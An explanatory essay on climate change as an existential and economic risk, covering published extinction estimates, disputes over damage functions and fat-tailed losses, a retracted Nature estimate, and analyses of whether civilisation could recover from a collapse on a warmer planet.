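| Ord (2020): 1 in 1,000 | Existential catastrophe within a century | A review of the science, then judgement |
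| Halstead (2022): below 1 in 100,000 | Extinction through direct effects, over all time | Simple models of extreme warming |
| Halstead (2022): about 1 in 100,000 | Existential catastrophe through indirect effects | A model of great-power war with estimated inputs |

These estimates are judgments rather than observed frequencies, since there are no past human extinctions to count. Halstead's figure for direct effects has the most scientific support. It draws on fossil fuel reserves, climate models and past hot periods, which all suggest that warming would leave some of the planet habitable. His figure for indirect effects is much less secure. He says that many of its inputs have almost no literature behind them, and that he struggles to get the total above 1 in 1,000, which is Ord's best guess.

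Ord's 1 in 1,000 is a personal estimate, not the output of a model. He said his estimates were roughly the right order of magnitude, but each could easily be three times too high or too low. Much of this one allows for what scientists might have missed, because he found no clear way for warming to cause extinction. In a 2024 talk, he said the risk had fallen since he wrote the book, because very high emissions now looked less likely and scientists had narrowed the range for how strongly the climate responds.

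80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, agrees that climate change is very unlikely to cause extinction directly. It thinks most of the existential risk comes from climate change making other threats worse, including great-power war and pandemics.

Some larger figures give the probability of extreme warming rather than of extinction. Yangyang Xu and Veerabhadran Ramanathan (2017) classed warming above 5°C as "beyond catastrophic", including existential threats, and warned of a 5% chance of very high warming if emissions went unchecked. They estimated the likelihood of that warming but didn't calculate how many people would survive it.

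In October 2026, the *Lancet* Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health named 17 threats that would each cause the loss of at least a billion years of healthy life by 2100. At the launch, co-chair Natalia Kanem said that two of them, nuclear war leading to famine and the malicious use of artificial intelligence, carry a "non-zero risk of human extinction during this very century". Climate change is one of the other 15 (Anderson, 2026, *Is The World Ending?*). According to *Human extinction 'now possible' doctors warn* (Cribb, 2026), the Commission sees climate breakdown as a real extinction risk in later centuries.

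The two accounts are compatible, since warming will continue after 2100 unless emissions stop. But neither gives a probability that climate change will cause extinction. The Commission based its odds of extinction on a 2022 forecasting tournament with 80 subject experts and 89 people with unusually good forecasting records. The tournament had separate extinction questions about artificial intelligence, nuclear weapons and pathogens, but not about climate change.

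### The dispute between Halstead and Kemp

In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Kemp and ten colleagues called catastrophic climate change "dangerously underexplored". They cited an analysis showing that reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, cover warming of 3°C or more much less than its likelihood warrants. They called for an IPCC special report on catastrophic outcomes but did not estimate the probability of extinction.

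They also argued against judging the risk by direct effects alone. Climate change has contributed to past societal collapses, and it could bring famine, extreme weather, war and disease at the same time. One of their examples was extreme heat. About 30 million people live in places where the average annual temperature is above 29°C. By 2070, about two billion might, including people in two countries with nuclear weapons.

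That projection assumed rapid population growth and high emissions, in a scenario that reaches 3.7°C by 2100 in Hausfather's runs. The highest of the new scenarios reaches 3.3°C, so the estimate of two billion people by 2070 is probably too high. The argument still holds with a lower number, because even half a billion people living in such heat could destabilise a nuclear-armed state.

In 2021, SJ Beard and several colleagues extended the idea of compounding failures by describing a possible "global systems death spiral," in which damage to nature weakens societies, which then do more damage to nature. For example, a farming crisis might lead people to clear more forest, which would dry out the climate and cause further crop failures. Beard also co-edited *The Era of Global Risk* (2023), which includes Kemp's chapter on ecological breakdown. This work describes how a collapse might unfold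 but does not estimate how likely it is.

Halstead and Kemp both think that the indirect effects matter most and that researchers have neglected them. They disagree about whether to use a rough number in the meantime. Halstead would rather use one, with warnings attached, because people have to set priorities now and will otherwise rely on guesses that nobody can check. Kemp and Beard think that giving such a small number implies far more knowledge than anyone has.

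They also reason differently about how disasters happen. Halstead estimates the probability of each step in a particular chain of events, and multiplying these probabilities quickly produces a small number. In a made-up example, a chain of four steps with a 10% chance each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching the end. But if there are 100 separate chains like it, the chance that at least one does is about 1 in 100. The steps also affect each other. For example, a government fighting a famine will be worse at handling an epidemic.

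This is a serious problem for any estimate based on one or two chains, but it isn't a reason to assume the risk is high. Many of the 100 chains might share a step that almost never happens, such as the death of every isolated community. People also interrupt chains by rationing food, sending aid, planting other crops and negotiating. When Russia stopped exporting grain after the 2010 heatwave, food prices rose and may have contributed to uprisings in the Arab world, but world trade in food continued.

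Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied to *Climate Endgame* that researchers had, if anything, paid too much attention to extreme scenarios, since thousands of studies used RCP8.5, a scenario with very high emissions. Both complaints can be fair, because scientists have often calculated what such emissions would do to rainfall or maize, but much less often how governments, armies and food traders would respond.

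Allowing for mistakes in Halstead's estimate makes the value of such research clearer. Suppose there is a 1% chance that he has overlooked something important. If the true risk in that case is 1 in 100, the overall risk is about 1 in 9,000, eleven times his figure. If it is 1 in 1,000, the overall risk is about 1 in 50,000, only twice his figure. A small doubt about his reasoning therefore matters a great deal only if the neglected cascades could be very dangerous.

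## How large an economic loss could climate change cause?

Most research on the harm from warming is about lost output, not extinction. The two risks overlap because climate change could cause an economic catastrophe whether or not it could cause an existential one. Estimates of the loss from 3°C of warming, roughly what current policies would lead to by 2100, range from 2% of world output to well over half. They differ partly because the loss is uncertain and partly because researchers measure different things.

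### From degrees to lost output

Economists convert warming into money with a damage function, a formula that gives the share of output lost at each temperature. In the simplest versions the loss grows with roughly the square of the warming. One that Nordhaus used for years is close to

D = 1 − 1 / (1 + (T/20.46)²),

where T is warming in °C since pre-industrial times and D is the share of output lost. Weitzman argued in 2012 that catastrophic thresholds called for a steeper curve, and added a term:

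D = 1 − 1 / (1 + (T/20.46)² + (T/6.081)^6.754).

He had no data from a world 6°C warmer. He chose the new term so that 6°C of warming would halve output, which seemed to him more believable than an 8% loss.

| Warming | Loss with the original curve | Loss with Weitzman's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1°C | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 2°C | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 3°C | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| 4°C | 3.7% | 8.9% |
| 6°C | 7.9% | 50% |

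The world has warmed by less than 1.5°C so far, and over that range the two curves are almost identical. Past data therefore can't show which is right, even though they differ sixfold at 6°C. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) calls the damage function the "most contested object" in models that combine the climate and the economy. Existing functions also rely on data that are severely limited, decades old, or both, according to *Developing data-driven damage and adaptation functions for Integrated Assessment Models* (2026).

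The size of the loss also depends on whether warming lowers the level of output or its growth rate, because a 3% cut in the level stays at 3% while a cut in growth compounds. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) tests one function in which 3°C of warming lowers world growth by about 0.6 percentage points a year. If growth would otherwise have been 2%, output would be about a quarter lower after 50 years at that temperature and 45% lower after 100.

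### Where the estimates come from

The oldest method is to add up estimates of the damage to farming, health, coasts and so on. The 2023 version of DICE, Nordhaus's model, starts with a loss of 1.62% at 3°C from a synthesis of published studies. It adds 1% for tipping points and 0.5% for omitted harms and remaining uncertainty, so almost half of the total is an allowance for things the synthesis didn't cover.

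Other economists look for statistical links between weather and economic growth. This method captures harms that nobody thought to list, but the effects of one hot year can differ from those of a lasting change in climate. A lasting change gives people more reason to adapt, but it can also cause damage that a single hot summer would not.

Results from this method vary widely. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025) compares eight statistical damage functions and finds notable differences. One source of disagreement is the temperature at which economies do best, which is 5.4°C in one paper and 13.0°C in another. Using data from 1,659 regions, Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner's *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages* (November 2026) finds that allowing some seasons to warm more than others increases the estimated damage to mid-century growth by about 16%.

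The largest estimates come from analysts who start with the worst outcomes. The IFoA's figure of a 50% loss between 2070 and 2090 comes partly from reverse stress testing, in which analysts assume a ruinous outcome and work out what could cause it. According to IEMA, a professional body for environmental managers, the actuaries considered it prudent to take the highest of a wide range of estimates. This is a sensible way to test whether a pension fund would survive, but it doesn't produce a central forecast.

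*Recalibrating Climate Risk*, which the University of Exeter and the think tank Carbon Tracker published in February 2026, asked climate scientists what economists were getting wrong. Experts see "meaningful probabilities of economic collapse" between 3°C and 4°C of warming, according to the report's abstract, reproduced in *Risk tails should be prioritized to limit the probability of catastrophe* (Nissen, 2026). Altiorem's summary of the report gives the number of scientists as 68.

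| Estimate | Size of the loss | Compared with | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* | 2.1% of world output at 3°C | The same economy without warming | Curve fitted to 69 published estimates |
| DICE-2023 | 3.1% of world output at 3°C | The same economy without warming | Adding up harms, plus allowances |
| US Congressional Budget Office, CBO (2025) | 5% chance of losing at least 21% of US output in 2100 | US output if temperatures stayed the same | Range of possible outcomes |
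| IFoA | 50% of world output, 2070–2090 | Not stated in the headline warning | Reverse stress test |
| *Recalibrating Climate Risk* | 44–88% at 3°C | Output in central banks' climate scenarios | Several damage curves, adjusted to experts' views |

These figures aren't directly comparable. The 21% is the threshold of a worst case for one rich country, the United States, and the CBO also gives a 5% chance that warming will raise American output by 6% or more. The 2.1% and 3.1% are central estimates for the world.

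The 44–88% range deserves less weight than its precision suggests. Climate scientists know more than economists about how heatwaves and ice sheets behave, but they are not necessarily experts on how firms and governments respond. Their survey supports the claim that the standard curves are too smooth more strongly than it supports a true loss near 66%.

### The retracted *Nature* estimate

Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) retracted one of the best-known estimates of the economic loss from climate change on 3 December 2025. Their paper, *The economic commitment of climate change* (*Nature*, April 2024), had projected that climate change would reduce world income by 19% within 26 years, compared with a world without further climate change. It put the cost at $38 trillion a year by 2049.

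Two critiques led to this (Retraction Watch, 2025). Thomas Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang found anomalies in the data for Uzbekistan. The original paper had projected a 62% loss by 2100, about three times as much as similar earlier studies, and removing Uzbekistan brought the result close to theirs. Christof Schötz argued that the original analysis treated regions as more independent than they were. Neighbouring regions often boom and slump together, so data from 1,000 of them contain much less information than data from 1,000 unrelated economies. He found that the results were no longer statistically significant after properly correcting for this.

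The authors fixed the data, changed their method and estimated a mid-century loss of 17%. PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) explains that *Nature* considered the changes too large for a correction, so the authors planned to submit a new version for peer review. Schötz says the revision still ignores many strong correlations.

The error also affected the long-term scenarios of the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and financial supervisors, which had used the paper's damage function. Carbon Tracker's *New NGFS scenarios represent progress on climate risk implications for financial institutions* puts the resulting losses at 15% of world output by 2050 and 30% by 2100 with 3°C of warming, three times the network's earlier figures. NGFS (2025) told users to take the retraction into account and promised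 a new method for the scenarios due at the end of 2026.

The retraction doesn't show that the damage will be small. EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* reports that the institute's own projections, which use different data, are of the same order of magnitude. But if data from one small economy can change the projected global loss by a factor of about three, this method's projections to 2100 are fragile.

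### Poorer than today, or poorer than expected?

Most of these losses are relative to a future in which people are much richer. Someone who reads "a 20% loss" as a fall from today's living standards will badly misunderstand it. The table shows average income 75 years from now, with today's income set at 100:

| Growth without warming | No climate loss | After a 20% loss | After a 50% loss | Loss that returns people to today's income |
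|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 442 | 353 | 221 | 77% |
| 1% a year | 211 | 169 | 105 | 53% |
| 0.5% a year | 145 | 116 | 73 | 31% |

With 2% annual growth, people who lost half their income to climate change would still be more than twice as rich as people today. If the loss built up evenly, their incomes would grow by 1.1% a year instead of 2%. A depression that halved output within a few years would be very different, because people would lose jobs and homes they already have. The date also matters. If the IFoA's 50% loss arrived in 2070 and meant half of what output would otherwise have been, people would be about 20% richer than today with 2% underlying growth, but about 20% poorer with 1%.

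Average world income could rise even if some countries became much poorer than they are today, so the average can hide the people who lose most. In PIK's revised analysis, the greatest harm falls on regions with low incomes and low past emissions.

The other problem is that the calculation assumes growth will continue. Carbon Tracker objects that even the central banks' 30% loss is subtracted from a baseline of strong growth that warming never interrupts. If warming undermined growth, people could end up in the bottom row of the table, where a loss of less than a third would make them poorer than they are now. Growth has continued through more than 1°C of warming, but this is weak evidence that it would continue at 4°C.

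### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The worst outcomes may matter more than central estimates. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) shows that the expected loss can be infinite if the probability of disaster falls too slowly as disasters get worse, a result known as the dismal theorem.

A simplified example shows how. Set η, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, at 2. A person's well-being is then −1/C, where C is consumption and today's level is 1. Halving C costs one unit of well-being, halving it again brings the total to three, and after that the loss roughly doubles with every halving. Suppose there is a 10% chance that consumption falls to a half, and compare two ways the probabilities might continue:

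| Consumption falls to | Loss of well-being | Contribution if each halving is 4 times less likely | Contribution if each halving is 2 times less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1/4 | 3 | 0.075 | 0.150 |
| 1/8 | 7 | 0.044 | 0.175 |
| 1/16 | 15 | 0.023 | 0.188 |
| 1/1,024 | 1,023 | 0.0004 | 0.200 |
| All possible falls | | 0.27 in total | No limit |

In the last column, every further halving adds about 0.2 to the expected loss, so the total grows forever. Weitzman's contribution was to argue that ignorance makes this kind of distribution hard to avoid. His argument runs as follows:

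1. Compare consumption now with consumption about two centuries from now, after climate damage. Call the growth between them Y, the logarithm of C.
2. An extra unit of future consumption is worth C^(−η), or e^(−ηY), which rises without limit as people approach destitution.
3. If Y follows a bell curve with a known mean μ and a known spread s, the expected value today of one guaranteed future unit is e^(−δ − ημ + η²s²/2), where δ is the discount rate on well-being over the whole period. This is finite, because a bell curve makes extreme falls fantastically unlikely.
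4. Nobody knows s. People have to estimate it from a limited number of observations, and disasters are rare, so the estimate might be too low. Allowing for that turns the bell curve into one with a "fat tail", where the probability of an extreme fall shrinks only as a power of its size.
5. The value of an extra unit rises exponentially as Y falls, and exponential growth eventually outruns any power. The expected value is therefore infinite, and more evidence doesn't change this as long as the amount is finite.

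Taken literally, the theorem implies that people should give up almost everything today to make the future slightly safer. A higher discount rate doesn't change this, since any fixed fraction of infinity is still infinite.

Weitzman didn't take the infinite answer literally. He proposed a cap based on the value of preventing the end of civilisation, similar to the value economists put on preventing a death. With the cap, the answer is finite but depends heavily on the value placed on civilisation's survival. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to the technicalities.

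### Nordhaus's reply

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, accepted the mathematics but thought its assumptions rarely held. One assumption is that zero consumption is infinitely bad. If that were true, people should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting Earth were 1 in 10^1,000,000. In practice, societies tolerate tiny risks of disaster when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

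Nordhaus also doubted that the tail was fat enough. Using output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, he found that declines of more than 50% over ten years made up 1.1% of his observations. But his estimates suggested a power of about 3, so each further halving of output is roughly eight times less likely. The harm grows at least eightfold with each halving only if η is 4 or more, which he considered higher than people's normal aversion to risk.

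This is reassuring about wars and slumps like those in his data, but less so about unprecedented warming. For falls of more than 70%, the estimated power was only 2.4, and much of the evidence came from Liberia. Like the record of past depressions, the sample includes no collapse of every major economy at once.

Weitzman and Nordhaus also disagreed about temperature. Weitzman assumed that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually bring a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, though he called these figures "wildly uncertain". He averaged the upper limits from 22 studies and then added feedbacks such as thawing permafrost. Nordhaus objected that combining independent studies should narrow the range, while averaging their limits keeps it as wide as in a typical single study. He calculated from 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data that a doubling could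 hardly cause more than about 12°C of warming. If temperature has a firm upper limit, his version of the theorem no longer gives an infinite loss.

Weitzman had already argued that even if physics limits the temperature, nobody knows what 12°C would do to human welfare, so the uncertainty moves from the climate to the damage function. That seems right, but it supports a large loss more than an infinite one. Once people put a finite value on humanity's future, the expected loss is again the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by how bad it would be, and estimating that probability still requires evidence.

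Nordhaus also pointed out that the theorem doesn't include policies, which matters even if the expected loss is infinite. If nothing people do can prevent the very worst outcomes, those outcomes shouldn't affect which policy they choose.

### More than one catastrophe

Pandemics and nuclear war also have fat tails. If a fat tail justified spending nearly all of the world's income on the climate, it would justify spending as much on each of them, and the world doesn't have enough income to do all three.

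Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck worked out what follows in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015). They showed that people can't judge large catastrophes one at a time, because preventing one changes how much it is worth paying to prevent the others. Let w be the share of consumption people would give up forever to avert one catastrophe alone, and τ the share it would actually cost. With η above 1, Martin and Pindyck convert these into

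B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1.

The best set of catastrophes to avert is the one with the highest value of

(1 + the sum of the Bs) / (the product of every 1 + K).

Suppose there are five equally bad catastrophes, η is 2, and averting any one is worth 20% of consumption but costs 15%. Each project passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. Together they look very different:

| Catastrophes averted | As good as changing everyone's consumption by |
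|---|---|
| 1 | +6.3% |
| 2 | +8.4% |
| 3 | +7.5% |
| 4 | +4.4% |
| 5 | −0.2% |

People do best by averting two of the five catastrophes and living with the risk of the other three. Averting all five is slightly worse than doing nothing. Each project makes people poorer, so paying for the next one hurts more, and the benefits don't grow fast enough to make up for it.

The effect is almost zero for cheap projects, because giving up 0.1% of consumption hardly changes the value of the next 0.1%. It matters for policies that would cost a large share of world income, so a case for such a policy is incomplete unless it covers both the climate and the economy.

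### War, migration and other omissions

None of these formulas can estimate the chance that warming will make civilisation collapse. The MIT Climate Portal quotes a researcher who says economists have no estimates of how climate change would affect crime or migration, and that migration caused by mass famine "could be really big". *The missing economic risks in assessments of climate change impacts* (2019) also lists among the omissions thresholds that trigger other thresholds when crossed, and impacts too severe for people to adapt to. The standard damage functions also leave out war between great powers.

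Output is also a poor measure of what people need to survive. Farming is only about 4% of the world economy, so a model that valued crops at their share of output would count the loss of half the world's harvest as a 2% loss, even though it could starve billions of people.

Defenders of the models reply that something has to trigger a collapse. If the direct costs of 3°C of warming are only a few percent of output, in a world several times richer than today's, it is hard to see why they would lead to a world war. Many bad policies cost as much, and few people expect them to end civilisation.

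The figure may be small partly because the models leave out the ways one failure causes another, which would weaken this reply. A world average can also hide the shock that starts such a chain. A drought that ruined harvests across Pakistan would barely affect global output, but it could destabilize a country with nuclear weapons. Still, these omissions are not evidence that the risk is high. A model that leaves out war will predict none at 2°C or at 6°C, and researchers would have to study how governments respond to hunger and mass migration to estimate the size of that error.

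## Would civilisation recover from a collapse?

Recovery here means a return to roughly today's technology, even with a smaller population. To recover from a collapse, whatever its cause, survivors would need to stay alive through the first few decades, resume farming if they had stopped, and eventually rebuild industry.

### The first decades

Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher who studied the question for the Forethought Foundation, published an analysis in 2020 of three possible catastrophes. She asked how likely each was to lead to extinction within about a generation if it also shut down the world's food, water and power systems:

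| Immediate deaths | Other damage | Initial survivors | People left after famine and fighting | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in a pandemic | None to infrastructure or climate | 4 billion | Millions to hundreds of millions | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90%, as in a nuclear war | Ruined infrastructure, up to ten years of extreme cold | 800 million | Hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions | Very unlikely |
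| 99.99%, as in a nuclear and biological war | Ruined infrastructure, up to ten years of extreme cold | 800,000 | Probably tens of thousands | Fairly unlikely |

She thought extinction would become more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 initial survivors, even without damage to infrastructure or the climate.

She is optimistic mainly because so few people would need to survive. A population of 100 to 1,000 probably has enough genetic diversity to grow again, and today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people. One to two billion people are already subsistence farmers. Other survivors would have some time to learn to farm while living on leftover supplies, which would last billions of people a year at most but could last 800,000 people more than a decade.

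Survivors would also be scattered, so a drought or an epidemic that killed one group might never reach the next. If there are n groups, and each independently has a chance q of dying out, the chance that all of them do is

qⁿ.

Suppose 800,000 people live in 80 groups of 10,000. If each group has a 99% chance of dying out, the chance of extinction is 0.99⁸⁰, or 45%. If each group's chance is 90%, which Rodriguez considers the highest believable figure, the chance of extinction falls to about 1 in 5,000.

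The formula gives much too low a chance of extinction if the groups share a danger. If there is a 5% chance of something that would kill every group, such as a disease that persists everywhere, the chance of extinction is at least 5% however many groups there are. Rodriguez acknowledges this and calls her analysis a first step. She spent ten hours or less on each part of it, and none of her three cases includes lasting warming.

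### Farming and industry a second time

Rodriguez turned to the longer term in a draft she stopped working on in April 2020. She published it more than two years later, with a warning that it was outdated and that parts were probably substantially wrong. In it, she assumes that the survivors' descendants lose both industry and farming and go back to hunting and gathering.

Farming seems easier to recover. People in several parts of the world began farming independently within about 5,000 years of each other, after the last ice age ended 11,700 years ago. The leading explanation is that crops need a mild, stable climate. Rodriguez therefore expects people to start farming again within years, if the climate allows it.

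Whether industry would return is harder to judge because it has arisen only once, in Britain. This may be only weak evidence that industrialisation is unlikely, since trade spread British inventions before anyone else had time to develop their own. Some historians think that the Roman Empire and Song-dynasty China came close to an industrial revolution, while others think Britain had a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture of invention.

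Rodriguez guessed that farming societies would take 10,000 years on average to industrialise if history ran again. As a pessimistic alternative, she assumed that there had been only a 10% chance of industry appearing as early as it did, which implies an average of about 90,000 years. She then estimated how much faster or slower survivors would be than their ancestors:

| What would be different | Effect on speed |
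|---|---|
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Better health and faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Books and other knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Leftover goods, less the resources already used up | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Possible hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |
| All multiplied together | About 3 to 90 times |

Dividing 10,000 years by these totals gives her best guess of 100 to 3,700 years. Dividing 90,000 years gives 1,000 to 33,000.

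Most of the estimated speed of recovery comes from institutions, the factor she calls very speculative. Without that factor, the best guess becomes roughly 1,100 to 18,000 years.

### From years to odds

To turn these times into odds, Rodriguez asked whether an asteroid, a supervolcano or some other natural disaster would wipe out humanity before it recovered. The genus *Homo* has survived for so long that its natural risk of extinction is probably below 1 in 870,000 a year. If recovery takes T years on average, and both recovery and extinction have a constant chance of happening each year, the chance that recovery comes first is

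870,000 / (870,000 + T).

The table also shows the odds if the natural risk were much higher, at 1 in 14,000 a year. That is close to the highest rate compatible with *Homo sapiens* having lasted 200,000 years.

| Average time to recover | Odds if natural risk is 1 in 870,000 | Odds if it is 1 in 14,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 99.99% | 99% |
| 3,700 years | 99.6% | 79% |
| 33,000 years | 96% | 30% |
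| 300,000 years, about as long as the first time | 74% | 4% |

Rodriguez's published range of 97% to 99.99% is based on the lower risk. Her 97% corresponds to a recovery time of 30,000 years, so the small difference from the table seems to be due to rounding.

The odds are high because even 33,000 years is short compared with 870,000. But the calculation starts after the survivors have made it through the first decades, and it leaves out all human-made dangers. If leftover weapons, new wars and engineered diseases added a 1 in 10,000 risk of extinction each year, the odds for a 3,700-year recovery would fall from 99.6% to 69%.

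The formula also assumes that people can always recover if they have enough time. If there is a 10% chance that something makes recovery impossible, the chance of recovery can't be higher than 90%, however quickly people would otherwise rebuild.

80,000 Hours' *Civilisation resilience* reports a lower estimate from Rodriguez, of about 90–97%, for a nuclear winter that kills 90–99.99% of people. It adds that there has been so little research that all of this could be mistaken. Haydn Belfield, who wrote a chapter on the subject for the book *How Worlds Collapse*, also concluded that unrecoverable collapse is unlikely, according to his comment on Happier World's *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*

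Agreement between researchers is weaker evidence here than it would be in a larger field. Lewis Dartnell, an astrobiologist who wrote *The Knowledge*, a popular guide to rebuilding civilisation, supervised both of Rodriguez's studies. He and Rodriguez also contributed to MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, which also discusses recovery.

### Books, skills and scrap metal

Survivors would have a big advantage over their ancestors because they could read about what had worked before. Books can last for centuries in dry air, though they may rot within years in the humid tropics. Rodriguez estimates that 80,000 of the world's approximately 2.6 million libraries are in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war.

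The most valuable knowledge is also fairly simple. People who knew that germs cause disease could boil water, wash their hands and dig latrines away from wells. They would probably live much longer than people did before 1800.

Advanced technology would be harder to relearn. Dartnell told 80,000 Hours that ordinary libraries may explain how people make something today, but don't set out the simpler steps a society would need to take first. He would like a manual that does. His own book has only 300 pages, and he admits it makes some tasks look easier than they are.

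A surviving example doesn't always help people recover a lost skill. According to Rodriguez, people mostly lost the ability to build in concrete and didn't regain it until 1824, even though the Pantheon was still standing in Rome. Small populations can also lose skills because most learners end up slightly worse than their teacher, and a small group may have nobody who surpasses the teacher. The inhabitants of one island group in Vanuatu forgot how to build seaworthy canoes and became stranded.

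Japan is the best example of rapid copying. In the 19th century, the Japanese sent people to Europe to study machines, bring some home and take them apart (Wiblin and Harris 2021, *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*). Japan modernised extremely quickly. But the Japanese could visit working factories and question the people who ran them, which survivors of a global collapse couldn't do.

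Salvage would make up for some of this. Dartnell points out that even badly rusted girders would be a very rich ore. Accurate metal screws took 200 to 300 years to develop, but survivors could find one and use it to cut more. During the Bosnian War, civilians built floating generators out of car alternators. These advantages would shrink if recovery took centuries, because cars can rust beyond recognition within decades.

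### Coal and oil

Survivors couldn't salvage fuel that people had already burned, and Dartnell thinks they would struggle to find much oil, since the easily reached deposits are mostly gone. But there is still plenty of coal near the surface, particularly in China and Russia. In 2018, a single American surface mine produced about 100 million tons, which Rodriguez notes is twice what Britain produced in 1850. There seems to be enough coal for at least one more industrial revolution, though perhaps not for many.

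People would need other sources of energy if they lived far from a coal mine, or if the collapse came after another century or two of mining. The intense heat needed to make steel, cement and glass would be the hardest to replace. Charcoal can provide it, and Brazilian companies already make steel with it. Forests would grow back over abandoned farms within a decade or two, but as the population grew, people would need that land for food again. England had this problem by Elizabethan times, when wood near the towns became scarce and expensive.

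Electricity would be easier. Researchers who attached a generator to a traditional windmill got more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year, and an average European's way of life takes about 40,000. Solar panels would have to come much later, because they need silicon almost as pure as that in computer chips.

In an essay for the magazine *Aeon*, Dartnell considered whether a society could industrialise without any fossil fuels. Long Now's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch* quotes his answer: "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult."

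MacAskill sees this as a reason to stop burning fossil fuels soon, so that survivors of a future disaster would have some left. Burning coal now would leave those survivors with less fuel and a hotter planet, and rebuilding with the remaining coal would heat the planet further.

### Institutions and past collapses

Of the factors in Rodriguez's estimate, the survival of institutions and values matters most and has the least evidence behind it. She argues that religions and political traditions have outlasted most tools. But Alexander Rose, executive director of the Long Now Foundation, has said that aqueducts and senate buildings are worthless without a society to maintain them. If survivors forgot how to run courts or enforce contracts, a library might not be enough to teach them.

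*Goliath's Curse* (Kemp, 2025) examines the rise and fall of more than 400 societies over 5,000 years. In his *Foreign Affairs* review of the book, Ikenberry (2026) lists the causes that Kemp found these collapses had in common, including overexpansion, inequality, corruption, environmental damage and poor leadership.

According to a critical review in Scoop, Kemp argues that past collapses were regional and often left most people better off, but that a collapse today would be global. The publisher's summary adds that it would probably be "swift and irreversible". Peace Magazine's review, *Goliath’s Curse*, finds Kemp's history stronger than his discussion of the future, and notes that critics accuse him of exaggerating the benefits of collapse.

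History shows that people can survive the loss of a state. When the Western Roman Empire fell, its population declined and some technical skills disappeared, but people kept farming and the Eastern Empire carried on. Most people in ancient societies grew food, so when a government fell, they might lose its protection, but they still had their fields and stopped paying its taxes.

This is much weaker evidence about a modern collapse. Only about a quarter of people now make a living from farming, and many of those rely on fertiliser, fuel and seed from elsewhere. Ancient societies had no industrial economy to lose. Regions that collapsed also had neighbours who could teach them lost skills or resettle them, so the 400 societies, like the record of national depressions, do not show whether civilisation would recover from a collapse everywhere at once.

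A global collapse would not necessarily be irreversible. In Wiblin and Harris's interview, Rodriguez argues that the survivors would live in separate groups again, so one group's failure would no longer bring down the others. The collapse would be permanent only if something kept every group from recovering.

### Rebuilding on a hotter planet

Lasting warming might hinder recovery. When Rodriguez published her old draft, she said she had become somewhat more pessimistic about recovery, and that extreme, long-lasting climate change was probably the biggest reason. Farming began only after the climate became stable, and all the societies in Kemp's study benefited from that stability. If warming made farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, people might remain without industry for millennia.

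Nuclear winter would end within about ten years, and the damage to output from an economic disaster seems to fade over several decades. Warming lasts far longer because carbon dioxide leaves the air slowly. The oceans absorb most of it over about a thousand years, but the rest remains until it reacts with rock. Rodriguez writes that temperatures wouldn't return to current levels for hundreds of thousands of years. Much of the warming would fade sooner, but some would outlast even her most pessimistic estimate of the time civilisation would need to recover, which is 33,000 years.

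Climate change could therefore make a collapse permanent without having caused it. If a pandemic destroyed civilisation in 2100, the survivors would have to rebuild in a world perhaps 3°C warmer than before the Industrial Revolution. A depression could also help cause a collapse, for example by leading to war, but it wouldn't leave a physical obstacle to recovery that lasted thousands of years.

How much warming would lower the odds of recovery depends on whether it would slow recovery or stop it. At a natural extinction risk of 1 in 870,000 a year, if warming made a 3,700-year recovery ten times slower, the chance of recovering before a natural extinction would fall from 99.6% to 96%. If it made industry impossible for 200,000 years, humanity would have only about a 79% chance of surviving that long.

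Warming of 3°C seems much more likely to slow recovery than to prevent it. MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (quoted in Crooked Timber's *On MacAskill’s What We Owe the Future, Part 1*, 2022) that warming would damage farming in the tropics, but would do less harm in temperate regions and would free up frozen land further north. He was explaining why warming probably wouldn't cause a collapse, so he could assume that people would still have modern ways to adapt. Survivors of a collapse would have no air conditioning, electric pumps or newly bred crops, but there would be far fewer of them, so they could limit their farming to the best land.

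Much greater warming would be a more serious obstacle. The interview with Rodriguez describes a "double catastrophe" from MacAskill's book, in which rival powers abandon their climate agreements and burn huge amounts of coal during an arms race. They then fight a war that destroys industry, leaving the survivors on a planet where most regions are too hot for people and livestock without air conditioning. Rodriguez found this plausible, unlike most other routes to permanent failure she had examined.

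Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, thought it unlikely that so many things would go wrong together. For example, coal would have to stay competitive for decades, and governments would have to choose not to cool the planet artificially even as it became unliveable. They discussed warming of as much as 17°C, far beyond any current projection for this century or the next.

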